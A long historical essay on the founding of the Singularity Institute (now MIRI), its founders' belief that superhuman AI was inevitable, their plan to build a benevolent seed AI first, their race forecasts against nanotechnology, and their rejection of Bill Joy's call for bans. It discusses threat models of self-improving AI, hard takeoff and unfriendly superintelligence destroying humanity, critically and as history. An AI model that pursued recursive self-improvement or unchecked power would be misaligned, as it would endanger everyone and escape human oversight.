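# Inevitability and the Singularity Institute's plan to build benevolent AI first

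## The singularitarians and the founding of the Singularity Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people and now campaigns to stop anybody from building them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a name it kept until January 2013. The founders believed that if civilisation survived, somebody would eventually create superhuman AI whatever they did, so the institute's original aim was to build it first and make it benevolent.

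### The founders' vocabulary

The founders used "the Singularity" to mean "the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence", as Yudkowsky (2000) defined it in *The Plan to Singularity*. They took the word from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and asked whether anyone could avoid it. The term refers to black holes. Current physics breaks down at the centre of a black hole, and the founders thought that forecasting breaks down in the same way once the future contains minds smarter than the forecaster's. Nova (2004), in *The Singularity Institute*, copied out a passage from the institute's website that gave this explanation. The passage also allowed for several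 routes to the event, including enhanced human brains and direct links between brains and computers, but the founders chose to pursue AI.

Their reason came from the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a machine smart enough to improve its own design would then spot further improvements and soon far surpass human intelligence. Good called this the "intelligence explosion". In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues treat "the Singularity" as a later name for the same thing.

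A "seed AI" is a program meant to start that process. It begins less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself. Each redesign makes it a little more intelligent and so better at the next one, and the cycle repeats until the program passes human ability. The approach appeals to a small organisation because human programmers have to write only the seed. A "hard takeoff" happens if the program goes very quickly from roughly human level to superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field).

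The institute used "Friendly AI", with a capital F, to mean an AI that benefits humans and continues to do so as it rewrites itself. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) explained "Friendly" as "benevolent". The term describes the AI's goals rather than its manners, and such an AI can change any part of itself, including those goals.

The founders mostly did not connect the Singularity with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, although readers who know the Singularity from popular books may do so. Yudkowsky later wrote that the kind of Singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's law. It mattered to the founders more practically, because a seed AI would need a very large computer. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky worried that the cost of a chip factory also keeps doubling, and that if ordinary buyers stopped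 wanting faster machines, hardware companies would not earn enough to build the next factory.

### Three mailing lists

The singularitarians met by email. In 1990, Max More and Tom Bell formed the Extropy Institute. According to the institute's *Support our future*, its purpose was to bring people together over emerging technologies and life extension. The institute's mailing list, Extropians, became a gathering place for transhumanists, who want technology to carry human beings past their biological limits. The list's tone was libertarian and very optimistic.

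Yudkowsky came across the idea of the Singularity in a library book, Vinge's *True Names*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled reading one sentence about human history passing beyond our understanding, thinking that Vinge was right, and then thinking that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later, on 18 November 1996, when he was seventeen, he announced an essay, "Staring into the Singularity", to the Extropians. In the announcement, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) offered readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

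In the 1998 post, Yudkowsky was still sure that the "Powers", his word for superintelligences, would be ethical, and he did not yet treat benevolence as something to engineer. He was no longer sure that their ethics would stop them from taking humans apart for spare atoms, but he was prepared to go ahead anyway. "Sooner or later, some generation will face the choice between Singularity and extinction," he wrote, and he saw no point in putting the choice off even if people could. The belief in inevitability therefore came before the concern with safety, and in 1998 it supported only haste.

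By the following spring some of the Extropians wanted less talk. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, reported three standing complaints about the parent list: too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many bad posts. His remedy was a new list with restricted membership. He judged that the movement had plenty of brains and not much money, and offered to relax the entry standards for any millionaire who was even vaguely interested. The charter ruled out debate on philosophy and ethics, and specifically on whether a future is desirable in principle. Anyone who wanted to argue about that could go back to the Extropians. (The charter dates the launch to 11 March 1999, but the email carrying it is from 5 April and announces a launch on 11 April, so "March" looks like a slip.)

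The members called themselves Singularitarians. An earlier definition of the word covered anyone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, narrowed it to someone who thinks the creation of greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to bring it about.

A third list, SL4, carried its first message on 6 February 2000, according to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", from Yudkowsky's scale of how much strange technology a person can think about comfortably.

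### From a plan to a corporation

In September 1999, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky asked the Extropians how their own institute and the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group in Palo Alto, had started. He wanted to know who the founders were, where the first money came from and what the charters looked like, and added that people could surely guess why. On 1 January 2000 he released *The Plan to Singularity*, a document of some 400 kilobytes. It proposed a nonprofit "Singularity Institute" to accept donations and pay for the first AI programming. Yudkowsky estimated that the institute would need around $100,000 to start, and $300,000 to be confident of lasting three years. He was extremely reluctant to be the founder himself, and asked readers with energy and charisma to call him.

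The *Plan* set a target date of 2010 at the latest because Yudkowsky expected armies to turn molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom, into weapons that could kill everyone. He wanted a superhuman AI to exist first.

In May, Yudkowsky (2000) announced a new version of an older technical paper on how to build a seed AI. In *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, he told the list that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". The paper changed his estimate of the work required. The *Plan* had called for an open-source project and a whole AI industry around it. In a note added after the founding, Yudkowsky explained that a better understanding of seed AI might let a private research team do the job with fewer resources. According to the Timelines chronology, he marked large parts of the *Plan* obsolete on 1 September 2000, when it was eight months old.

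The institute's money and people came through the Extropians mailing list. Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Yudkowsky had both been on it for years. Sabine Stoeckel (later Atkins), a foreign-language correspondent from Bavaria, had joined at the end of 1998 and seldom posted. In *Introducing another Atkins*, Sabine Atkins (2000) wrote that she had met her husband Brian on the list and moved to the United States that July. She signed herself as a director of the new institute.

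The three incorporated the institute in Atlanta that same month, but sources differ on the day. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on the institute, gives 22 July. The institute's own "About" page, which Timelines quotes, gives 27 July. The institute's tax return for 2000 gives only the month. The later date is safer because it comes from the institute's own statement about its incorporation, while the Wikipedia article leaves Sabine Atkins out of the founding. Nobody disputes the state, and MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), its annual return to the US tax authorities, still lists Georgia as its legal domicile.

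In *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, Yudkowsky (2001) announced on 8 April that the institute now had charity status, that donations were tax-deductible, and that the world had moved "just a little closer to the horizon".

### What the institute was for

Sources disagree more about the institute's original purpose than about its founding date. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, another copy of a Wikipedia article, the founding aim was to accelerate AI development, and concern with risk took over only in 2005. *Singularity Institute* (2011), an earlier copy, says the founders wanted to develop safe AI software and raise public awareness.

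The institute's tax returns are better evidence than either. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page lists returns starting with the one for 2000, a year earlier than the public index in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. According to Timelines, that first return gave the institute's primary purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute kept that wording through 2006.

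That rules out the idea that the institute's concern with safety began in 2005. It does not quite prove what the founders had in mind when they incorporated, since a return for 2000 was presumably written in 2001, when Yudkowsky was finishing his book-length treatment of Friendly AI. Emails from the first weeks provide some further evidence. When Natasha Vita-More, a fellow Extropian, asked whether the institute meant to do research on the Singularity or to "exercise a belief system", Yudkowsky (2000), in the thread *Simplify! A modest proposal*, replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." Brian Atkins (2000), a director, followed up by referring anyone interested in conferences and spreading the word to somebody else's website. Neither reply mentioned benevolence. Yet later that September, in a thread about why an AI would want to be friendly at all, Yudkowsky was losing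 patience with people on the list and complained that he had been making his case for weeks.

Most likely, the aim of building AI was there from the start, and benevolence became a requirement over the following months. Yudkowsky described a change of this kind in the April 2001 revision of the *Principles*. He recalled having once been sure that a superintelligence would be supremely ethical, and remarked that things had become a bit more complicated since "the invention of Friendly AI".

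"Accelerate" also has some basis. It fits the *Plan* of January 2000, which envisaged an AI industry and a race against nanotechnology, better than it fits the institute as it stood in July, which meant to write the decisive program in-house. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky wrote that the long-term purpose was to design, develop and teach the seed AI that would become "the first transhuman Artificial Intelligence". The institute was also beginning to make the case for Friendliness to other AI projects, in case one of them built a transhuman AI first.

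### The argument

The founders never set out their reasoning as a list. Put together, their writings up to 2001 contain this argument:

1. If civilisation survives, somebody will eventually build superhuman AI.
2. Nobody can stop that from happening.
3. The first superhuman AI will settle what the future is like.
4. A small group can build the first one, and can make it benevolent.

Therefore, such a group should build it.

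The first of these is the inevitability premise, which Yudkowsky stated most plainly in the *Plan* when he considered putting survival stations in space so that some people would outlive a nanotechnological war. He thought even these survivors would eventually reach the Singularity: "Given enough time, someone will code an AI." The premise therefore depended on someone surviving. He expected that if the world were left to itself, it would end in such a war without reaching the Singularity.

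The second premise is a separate claim, because something can be coming and still be stoppable. Yudkowsky based it on the rule of thumb that you should assume at least one person in a large group will do whatever you are worried about. He was also willing to be that person. Under the *Plan*, the project would move to Australia or, if necessary, China if American law turned hostile.

By the third, the founders meant the AI itself, not which people would end up in charge. Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to suppose that the first group to succeed would rule the universe while everyone else scratched out a living. He expected the forces involved to be so large that differences between humans would not matter. In his view, the outcome depended on how the first such mind was made, and the 2005 encyclopedia article, *Yudkowsky*, attributes the same view to the institute.

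The fourth premise was the newest, and it combines two claims. Yudkowsky had denied the first in January 2000, when he held that a true mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding. By 24 September, in the thread *Why would AI want to be friendly?* (2000), he expected the whole seed AI effort to be cheap. His theory had changed in between, but nobody had built anything. The second claim, that the builders could make the AI benevolent, had even less support when the institute opened, and the argument depends on it most. Without it, the third premise counts against the conclusion, because a group that wins the race with an AI it cannot make benevolent has settled the future badly for everyone.

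## What the founders thought was certain, and what they thought could change

Yudkowsky wrote in the *Plan* that "there will be a Singularity, sooner or later", but only if somebody survived. Yet he also called the document an "interventionist timeline", meaning that he was describing how to change the future rather than predicting it.

Yudkowsky treated the arrival of superhuman intelligence as certain if humanity survived, but he thought a determined effort could move the date by ten years or more. He was still changing his mind about whether it would be good for people. In January 2000 he wrote that people were in no position to be picky about what kind of Singularity they got. By 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI*, he counted most forms of unfriendly AI among the things that could end the human race.

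### Certain, if anyone survives

The argument that superintelligence would arrive relied on very long timescales. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky argued that if humanity lasted another thousand years, somebody would create an AI or start re-engineering human brains, whatever safeguards were in place. He thought evolution alone would produce superintelligence within a million years.

Yudkowsky also drew on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of older civilisations. If a species could carry on for ever with minds like ours, he reasoned, some older species would have done so and spread everywhere, including here. He concluded that whatever happens to intelligent species must happen to all of them, even those that tried harder to avoid it than humans ever could. This is weak evidence for superintelligence in particular, because the sky would look just as empty if every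 species destroyed itself or if intelligent life were extremely rare. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not think of any outcome that fitted what astronomers see.

He guessed in the *Plan* that even a nuclear war would only set civilisation back by ten to fifty years, after which people would end up in much the same situation. He suggested storing what was known about AI and computer hardware in a time capsule that could last a thousand years.

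Even so, he thought the Singularity would happen because people made it happen, not because it was destined. He said you were welcome to believe it was humanity's inevitable moral destiny, "as long as you keep quiet about it".

Others in the movement left out the condition. Dan Clemmensen, a contributor to the mailing lists, thought the eventual creation of a superintelligence was inevitable. In *Paths to the Singularity*, Clemmensen (1996) argued that people should therefore hurry, because delay was probably futile if the superintelligence was going to be bad, and would deny its benefits to everyone who died in the meantime if it was going to be good. He saw no point in trying to design a good one, since either another group would build a superintelligence first or the effort would make no difference.

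That reasoning works if nothing anyone does can affect how the superintelligence turns out, and the Singularity Institute came to exist to deny that. If designers can influence the result, delay might improve it. Yudkowsky put the world's deaths at 150,000 a day, which is about 55 million a year, or just under 1% of the six billion people alive in 2000. Suppose a good superintelligence would save everyone then living and a bad one would kill them all. Counting only those people, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good outcome by about one percentage point.

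*Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, edited by Worley, also called the Singularity inevitable and gave this as the reason for concentrating on safety. Worley added that most Singularitarians agreed that if the Singularity had not happened by 2030, some disaster had probably prevented it. This claim could be found wrong in 2031 if there had been neither a Singularity nor a disaster. Yudkowsky's "sooner or later" has no date attached, so no number of quiet decades would count against it. For the same reason, it gives no reason to hurry towards a target of 2010, since the Singularity could be a thousand years away.

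### Why somebody would always build it

Vinge had already given the movement its main reason for expecting someone to go ahead. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so anyone who holds back loses it to others.

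Vinge was less sure that the Singularity could happen at all. Some researchers suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than most people believed. If they were right, the computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and Vinge thought that hardware might then level off in the early 2000s without any machine ever waking up. He also thought people had some influence over the form the event would take. Humans would set it off, and even small actions at the start could shape it, though he conceded that the right action might not be obvious.

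Yudkowsky's rule that at least one member of a large group will do what you are worried about comes from a similar thought. He gave no formula for it, but simple probability shows when it holds. Suppose that n groups are able to build AI, and that each one decides independently to do so with probability p. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each group has only a 5% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 23% with five groups and more than 99% with a hundred. The rule is therefore strong only when many groups have the ability. It also assumes that the groups decide independently. If one treaty or one frightening accident would sway all of them, a hundred groups may be no harder to stop than a few.

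The *Plan* also includes what Yudkowsky called "Clemmensen's Law". Clemmensen held that society as it stands is good enough to reach the Singularity. He thought modest reforms would barely change the date, and radical ones would probably delay it because of the upheaval, however efficient the new system turned out to be. Yudkowsky summarized this as "Don't meddle", meaning that Singularitarians should not get sidetracked by politics.

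The law is somewhat at odds with a plan to bring the Singularity forward by a decade. Yudkowsky could reply that the law does not cover writing an AI, because that is not a reform of society. But Clemmensen had also conceded that a big enough upheaval could delay the Singularity, which would interest anyone who wanted a delay.

### Why waiting would not make it safer

In 2001, Yudkowsky added an argument about computing power in *Creating Friendly AI*. He imagined a line showing how intelligent a researcher has to be to create AI. The line starts far above any human and slowly sinks, because researchers with more computing power need to understand less. Below the line is a row of peaks, one for each of the best AI projects. When the line touches the tallest peak, that project creates AI. Most people instead pictured computing power as a rising curve, and expected somebody to create AI when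 it crossed the fixed line of the human brain.

Making the AI Friendly takes intelligence too, but Yudkowsky did not expect that requirement to sink. He thought Friendliness was a matter of design and depth of understanding, and a faster computer does not obviously help with either. This gives three stages:

- At first, creating AI is harder than making it Friendly. Anybody clever enough to do the one is probably clever enough to do the other.
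- Later, the line for creating AI drops below the level needed for Friendliness. From then on, some people can build an AI but cannot make it safe.
- With a vast surplus of computing power, any good hacker might manage it, and eventually somebody might create an AI by accident.

The surplus would also change the competition between projects. Yudkowsky expected that while computing power was scarce, Friendliness would take no more than a tenth of the programmers' hours, so a careless rival would gain little by skipping it. With plenty of computing power, a project could breed programs by directed evolution, keeping whichever performed best. Friendliness is harder to achieve that way and could become the most time-consuming part of the job. A project that skipped it would then finish first. Yudkowsky thought humanity might come through all right with ten leading projects in that position, "but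 not a hundred".

He concluded that the best time to create a Friendly AI was shortly after computers first became powerful enough.

Much depends on whether Friendliness really can be solved by thought alone. If researchers learn to make AI safe mainly by experimenting on the AIs they already have, then better machines will make safety easier too. Even if the problem stays equally hard, people can keep working on it, and a theory that no one could work out in 2001 might be in textbooks thirty years later.

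Yudkowsky wrote that delaying research on Friendliness would not make it any easier, which is a narrower claim than "delay is bad". On his model, slower growth in computing power would slow the sinking line and give the theorists more time. His reason for rejecting such a slowdown came from outside the model. He argued that it would let other dangerous technologies, by which he meant nanotechnology in particular, gain on AI. So the case for hurrying depended on how dangerous those technologies were and how soon they would come.

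### The race with nanotechnology

To find out which technology would come first, Yudkowsky used what he called CRNS time, short for "Current Rate No Singularity". A CRNS date is when a technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace, nobody intervened and none of the other technologies on the list arrived to speed it up. The dates in the *Plan* were his best guesses:

| Technology | CRNS date |
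|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier |
| Adults with brains re-engineered for rationality | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands that link a mind to a computer | 2020 |
| People whose brains were modified in childhood | 2030 |
| Uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) | 2040 |
| Uploading for everybody | 2060 |

Yudkowsky kept moving his estimate for the arrival of nanotechnology earlier. Eric Drexler, the engineer who made the idea famous, had told *Wired* in 1995 that it would arrive in 2015, and Yudkowsky was still using that year in July 1999. For the *Plan* he drew up a probability curve with its midpoint at 2012 and a 95% chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier because of reported breakthroughs and large new investments.

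He expected armies and other powerful organisations to develop the weapons as fast as they could and use them for blackmail or attack, while individuals tried to break into the systems and seize control. He thought certain built-in features of nuclear weapons had made nuclear war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack them. He admitted he found the descent into chaos hard to picture, and referred readers to other people's arguments, including Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, in the Foresight Institute's archives. Gubrud expected roughly equal rivals to feel pressure to begin a military build-up before the other side did. Once their forces were close together at sea and in space, whoever struck first would have the advantage. But Gubrud's scenario involved arms factories run entirely by advanced AI, so it fits poorly with a forecast that put nanotechnology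 ten years ahead of AI.

The target followed from Yudkowsky's forecasts. He expected AI to take twenty years from the start of 2000 at the current rate of progress, and nanotechnology to take ten. To finish AI by 2010, people would have to fit twenty years of ordinary progress into ten, or into five to finish by 2005, which he preferred. He thought this was plausible because AI was easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up. He called uploading basically impossible because it would have needed forty years of progress in ten, in fields that were much harder to speed up.

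Yudkowsky made clear that 2010 was the deadline, not the most likely date. In October 1999, nine months before the institute existed, he posted a more cheerful "hoped-for timeline" in *>H: The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999). In it, nothing much happens until July 2007, when the Singularity Institute borrows all the spare computing power on the planet for a day and announces that it is testing an AI.

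People on the mailing list attacked both the dates and the comparison of dangers. A subscriber who called himself den Otter pointed out that, by the July 1999 figures, nanotechnology would arrive five years before AI, which was "ample time to wipe out civilization" if it was as dangerous as Yudkowsky said. He also thought Yudkowsky was afraid of the wrong thing. That March he had told Yudkowsky that nanotechnology was fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people. He argued that people could hide from it, perhaps on Mars, or even fight it, but could do neither with a superhuman AI. He proposed that a small group upload themselves first and decide later about everyone else, a plan that had little appeal outside such a group. But his comparison of the two dangers was fair. Yudkowsky answered in the *Principles* that an intelligence, unlike a weapon, can at least have a conscience.

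In the thread *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, a subscriber objected to the 25-year gap between nanotechnology and uploading, arguing that if nanotechnology was so powerful, uploading would follow within about five years. That is probably right, but CRNS dates are meant to leave out the ways one technology speeds up another. They can show which technology is likely to come first, but not what happens afterwards.

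Yudkowsky knew that nanotechnology would speed up AI as well, because if it came first it would soon produce enormously fast computers. The *Plan* therefore proposed designing a "brute force" seed AI in advance, so that it could be run as soon as those computers existed. This AI would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through far more possibilities. He called designing it the single most effective way to prepare for losing the race to nanotechnology.

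### A rule for choosing between futures

The *Plan* ends with a method for making decisions like these, which Yudkowsky called "navigation". You list the possible futures and give each one a value. For each action you might take, you estimate the probability of every future. You multiply each probability by the value of that future and add up the results:

value of action A = Σ P(future F, given A) × V(F)

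Then you choose the action with the highest total.

To illustrate, Yudkowsky imagined an action A1 that leads to nanowar with a probability of 30% and to the Singularity with a probability of 50%. The alternative, A2, leads to nanowar with a probability of 20% and to the Singularity with a probability of 45%. A2 is safer but less likely to succeed. He did not assign values, and the answer depends on them. Let the Singularity be worth 1, let any future with neither event be worth 0, and call the value of nanowar w. Then

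A1 = 0.50 + 0.30w
A2 = 0.45 + 0.20w

A1 scores 0.05 + 0.10w higher than A2, so it is the better choice only if w is greater than −0.5. If nanowar is no worse than never having a Singularity, w is 0 and A1 scores higher, 0.50 to 0.45. If nanowar is as bad as the Singularity is good, w is −1 and A2 scores higher, 0.25 to 0.20.

The founders' belief in inevitability changes this calculation. Under A1, 20% of the probability goes to futures with neither nanowar nor a Singularity, and under A2 it is 35%. Yudkowsky thought such a future could not last, and that life as we know it would end when people either blew themselves up or invented better minds. On that view, these futures are undecided, and each has some chance q of eventually reaching the Singularity. The total chance of a Singularity is then 0.50 + 0.20q under A1 and 0.45 + 0.35q under A2, so A2 is better whenever q is more than one third.

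So the case for hurrying depends on how well the world is likely to do if it puts the question off. In March 1999, Yudkowsky gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". If q is 30%, A1 is better by half a percentage point, so somebody slightly more hopeful would pick A2.

Nobody should read much into a margin like that. Yudkowsky invented the figures as an illustration and said he had never used the arithmetic. He also had a rule against using the method when small changes in the assumptions would reverse its advice, as they would in his own example.

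He took from it the more general lesson that an effort matters according to how far it shifts the probabilities, not how high they are to begin with. He applied this to people who wanted the first superintelligence to be an uploaded human rather than an AI. He argued that even if they were right, they should not sabotage AI projects, because the infighting would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely.

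### The case for AI first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more carefully for the same order, superintelligence before nanotechnology, in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among eleven ways in which intelligent life on Earth might suddenly end. But he wanted superintelligence early because he thought it would help with other dangers. It could advise on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology, shortening the time between the first dangerous replicating machines and an adequate defence against them. He thought that getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, and that the dangers of superintelligence were ones "that we will have to face at some point no matter what".

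Yudkowsky had pointed out the same lopsidedness in *Creating Friendly AI*. He argued that success with AI would reduce the risk from nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the risk from AI. He also believed that AI was safer than nanotechnology, but he called this logically beside the point.

Suppose AI has a chance a of destroying humanity and nanotechnology has a chance n. If AI comes first, humanity survives with probability 1 − a, assuming that an AI that goes well removes the risk from nanotechnology entirely. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, with probability (1 − n)(1 − a), which is always lower. With a at 50% and n at 20%, the chance of survival is 50% if AI comes first and 40% if nanotechnology does. In this example AI should come first even though it is much more dangerous than nanotechnology.

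Bostrom's argument for building AI before nanotechnology depends on the premise that superintelligence will be built "no matter what". If people could instead get through nanotechnology and then never build superintelligence, their chance of survival would be 1 − n, or 80%, and building AI first would be a terrible idea.

The calculation also treats AI as equally dangerous whenever it arrives, though hurrying might well make it more dangerous. In the example, building AI first is safer only if the rushed AI's own risk stays below 60%. If rushing raised that risk from 50% to 65%, humanity would be safer facing nanotechnology first and building AI slowly afterwards. Slowing down nanotechnology would let AI come first without a rush, but Yudkowsky opposed that for much the same reasons he opposed bans on AI.

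### How the nanotechnology forecast fared

The nanotechnology had not arrived by 2010, or by 2020, the end of the range to which Yudkowsky had given a 95% chance. As of late 2026, nobody has built a general-purpose machine that assembles things atom by atom. AI was expected to come ten years after nanotechnology but has progressed much further.

Plenty of other forecasts failed too. The inventor Ray Kurzweil once shared a panel with a Nobel laureate who said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years off. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil agreed that they would take a hundred years at the current rate of progress, but argued that progress was speeding up so quickly that they would take only 25. He was writing shortly after 2000, so the 25 years are now about up. A 2014 blog post, *rupturing nanotech rapture*, responded to a critic in the engineering magazine *IEEE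 Spectrum* who had seen little progress in fifteen years. The post replied that the Human Genome Project had also looked hopeless halfway through, and suggested that advanced molecular manufacturing might arrive by around 2025.

Even the enthusiasts moved their dates. *Singularity, part 4*, an essay on the website of Drexler's old allies at the Foresight Institute, estimated that a major, well-funded effort might produce some limited laboratory prototypes within a decade. The essayist did not expect anyone to make that effort, and thought 2030 or even 2040 more realistic.

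In October 2000, a reader of the Extropians list had warned in a thread about Yudkowsky that this sort of precision was foolish. The reader agreed that an explosion of intelligence was becoming possible, but thought it might come by 2020, in 2520 or tomorrow. Yudkowsky later took much the same view. In a comment on an Econlib blog post (2016), he said he did not know when advanced AI would arrive and that nobody else had good knowledge of this either. He gave the example of the physicist Enrico Fermi, who thought useful nuclear power was fifty years away, two years before he oversaw the construction of the first reactor. On his website, Yudkowsky describes everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete", which includes all the CRNS dates.

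The failed forecast removes the deadline, but it doesn't affect the claim that AI will come sooner or later. In the calculation above, the risk from nanotechnology over these years turned out to be zero, so rushing AI would have brought forward AI's own risk without protecting anyone from nanotechnology. The founders' remaining reasons for hurrying were the people who die every day and the sinking line, and the sinking line is at least as good a reason for slowing down the computers.

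### What competition can make certain

Scholars have long argued about technological determinism, roughly the view that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt. That debate bears on whether the founders were right to call the arrival inevitable. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to settle part of the dispute by arguing that the determinists and their critics could both be right, because they tend to look at different scales. On a small scale, people make choices about a technology that could have gone another way. Over long periods and across many societies, economic and military competition limits which choices last. A society that turns down a useful technology falls behind those that adopt it and eventually has to copy them or give way. Dafoe called this mechanism "military–economic adaptationism".

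On this account, the founders' claims about the next thousand years were their best supported. Competition could make AI very likely in the long run while leaving much uncertain about which decade it arrives in and who builds it. The order in which technologies arrive isn't fixed either. According to another essay from the Foresight Institute, the pressures holding back other fields have pushed inventive people into software. The essayist would have been as happy to tinker with a flying car as with AI, but the incentives and obstacles all favoured AI. That may partly explain why AI arrived before nanotechnology. Yudkowsky was right that AI was the easier of the two to speed up, and the rest of the world sped it up without following his plan.

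History gives some reason to doubt even the long-run claim. In *No True Scotland*, criticalmaas collects cases of premodern societies whose technology developed in surprisingly different ways, and argues that more paths are open than people tend to assume. criticalmaas also takes seriously the objection that we may learn little about the modern world from such cases. The objection is reasonable, since those societies did not face rivals who could read about an invention the same day.

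The institute's own researchers eventually treated inevitability as an open question. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that people might be able to create an intelligence explosion and decide not to, or decide to go slowly. But Carl Shulman, who worked at the institute, pointed out that states in an arms race might pursue even very dangerous research if a lead in AI brought overwhelming military power (Shulman 2011). He did not take the outcome for granted, and proposed using the history and theory of nuclear weapons to work out how strong that incentive would be.

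The comparison with nuclear weapons is helpful, but it has an important limit. Unlike a government that builds a bomb, one that builds a superintelligence it cannot control gains nothing over its rivals and will probably not survive. Competition favours technologies that benefit whoever adopts them, so it pushes governments and companies towards superintelligence only as long as they expect to control the result.

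## Why they rejected bans and regulation

In April 2000, three months before the founders incorporated the institute, the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed something close to a ban on superhuman AI because of its dangers. Yudkowsky answered him a year later in the last part of *Creating Friendly AI*. That part is the founders' fullest defence of their second premise, that nobody can stop superhuman AI from arriving.

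### Joy's proposal

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned *Wired* readers about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology because he had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, but Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge. He also thought their products could copy themselves, so a small group might start a catastrophe that kept growing on its own.

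He expected computers to be powerful enough for human-level intelligence by about 2030, but he did not trust people to design such machines well. After twenty years of trying to make computers reliable, he had concluded that "we tend to overestimate our design abilities". He made this argument before the institute existed, but it is a good objection to the institute's plan.

Joy considered leaving Earth, but that would abandon most people, and the danger might follow those who left. He thought defensive shields, such as an artificial immune system against runaway nanomachines, would be about as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. The remaining option was to give up the most dangerous technologies and the research that leads to them, which he called relinquishment.

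Joy's main precedent was biological weapons, which the United States gave up developing without waiting for other countries to do the same. As he told it, Americans realised that inventing such weapons would take enormous effort, but that rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily. A country in the lead could therefore make itself safer by stopping. International conventions against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993.

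Joy admitted that this would be hard to repeat. The new technologies were mostly commercial, so inspectors would have to examine private companies on an unprecedented scale, which would mean some loss of privacy and trade secrets. He wanted scientists to take something like a Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke the rules. His precedent is also less encouraging than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention, which provided for no inspectors, and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years.

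People could believe the technologies were inevitable and still support rules. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, told Joy that the technologies were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Yudkowsky rejected both relinquishment and regulation.

### Nobody can decide for everybody

Joy repeatedly wrote that "we" must give up these technologies. Yudkowsky replied that humanity is not united enough to act as a "we". If it were, he thought, it could end world hunger or make every country a liberal democracy much more easily than it could decide not to build AI.

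He also distinguished technologies that a ban only has to keep rare from those it has to stop completely. Opponents of human cloning can be fairly satisfied if cloning remains secretive, expensive and uncommon. He called AI and nanotechnology "catalytic". A ban on either fails the first time anyone builds it.

At most, he could imagine the United States and most other countries adopting an official policy against AI. But computers would keep improving, which would put AI within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then smaller groups, then a lone hacker in a basement. Eventually AI might emerge by accident.

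One could also try to stop computers from improving. Yudkowsky said that before believing anyone could do this, he would like to see them persuade the whole planet to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses, or turn the United Nations into a worldwide liberal democracy.

These tests are very demanding, and he set no comparable test for his own plan, such as first building a less powerful benevolent AI as a trial. They also demand more than a ban would require. The world has not given up nuclear weapons, but inspectors still track a great deal of uranium. Governments could similarly restrict the largest computers without making everyone give up theirs.

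The argument about "we" is stronger. A ban needs people to agree to it, people to enforce it and a way to deal with those who refuse, and Joy had said little about dealing with refusal. But Yudkowsky's sequence from states to lone hackers depends on how much computing power AI requires. If it requires a building full of specialized chips, most of those in his sequence cannot build it, at least for a while.

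### What a failed ban would do

Yudkowsky thought that trying to ban AI and failing would be worse than not trying. He expected a ban to stop researchers from openly sharing work on Friendliness and to drive AI projects out of public view. He also expected the lead to pass to countries or groups that ignored the law, which he thought were less likely to care about making AI benevolent.

A ban would also slow progress in AI much more than progress in computer hardware. On his model of computing power, the reverse would be better, because if AI is slowed more, people will eventually build it with more computing power and less understanding.

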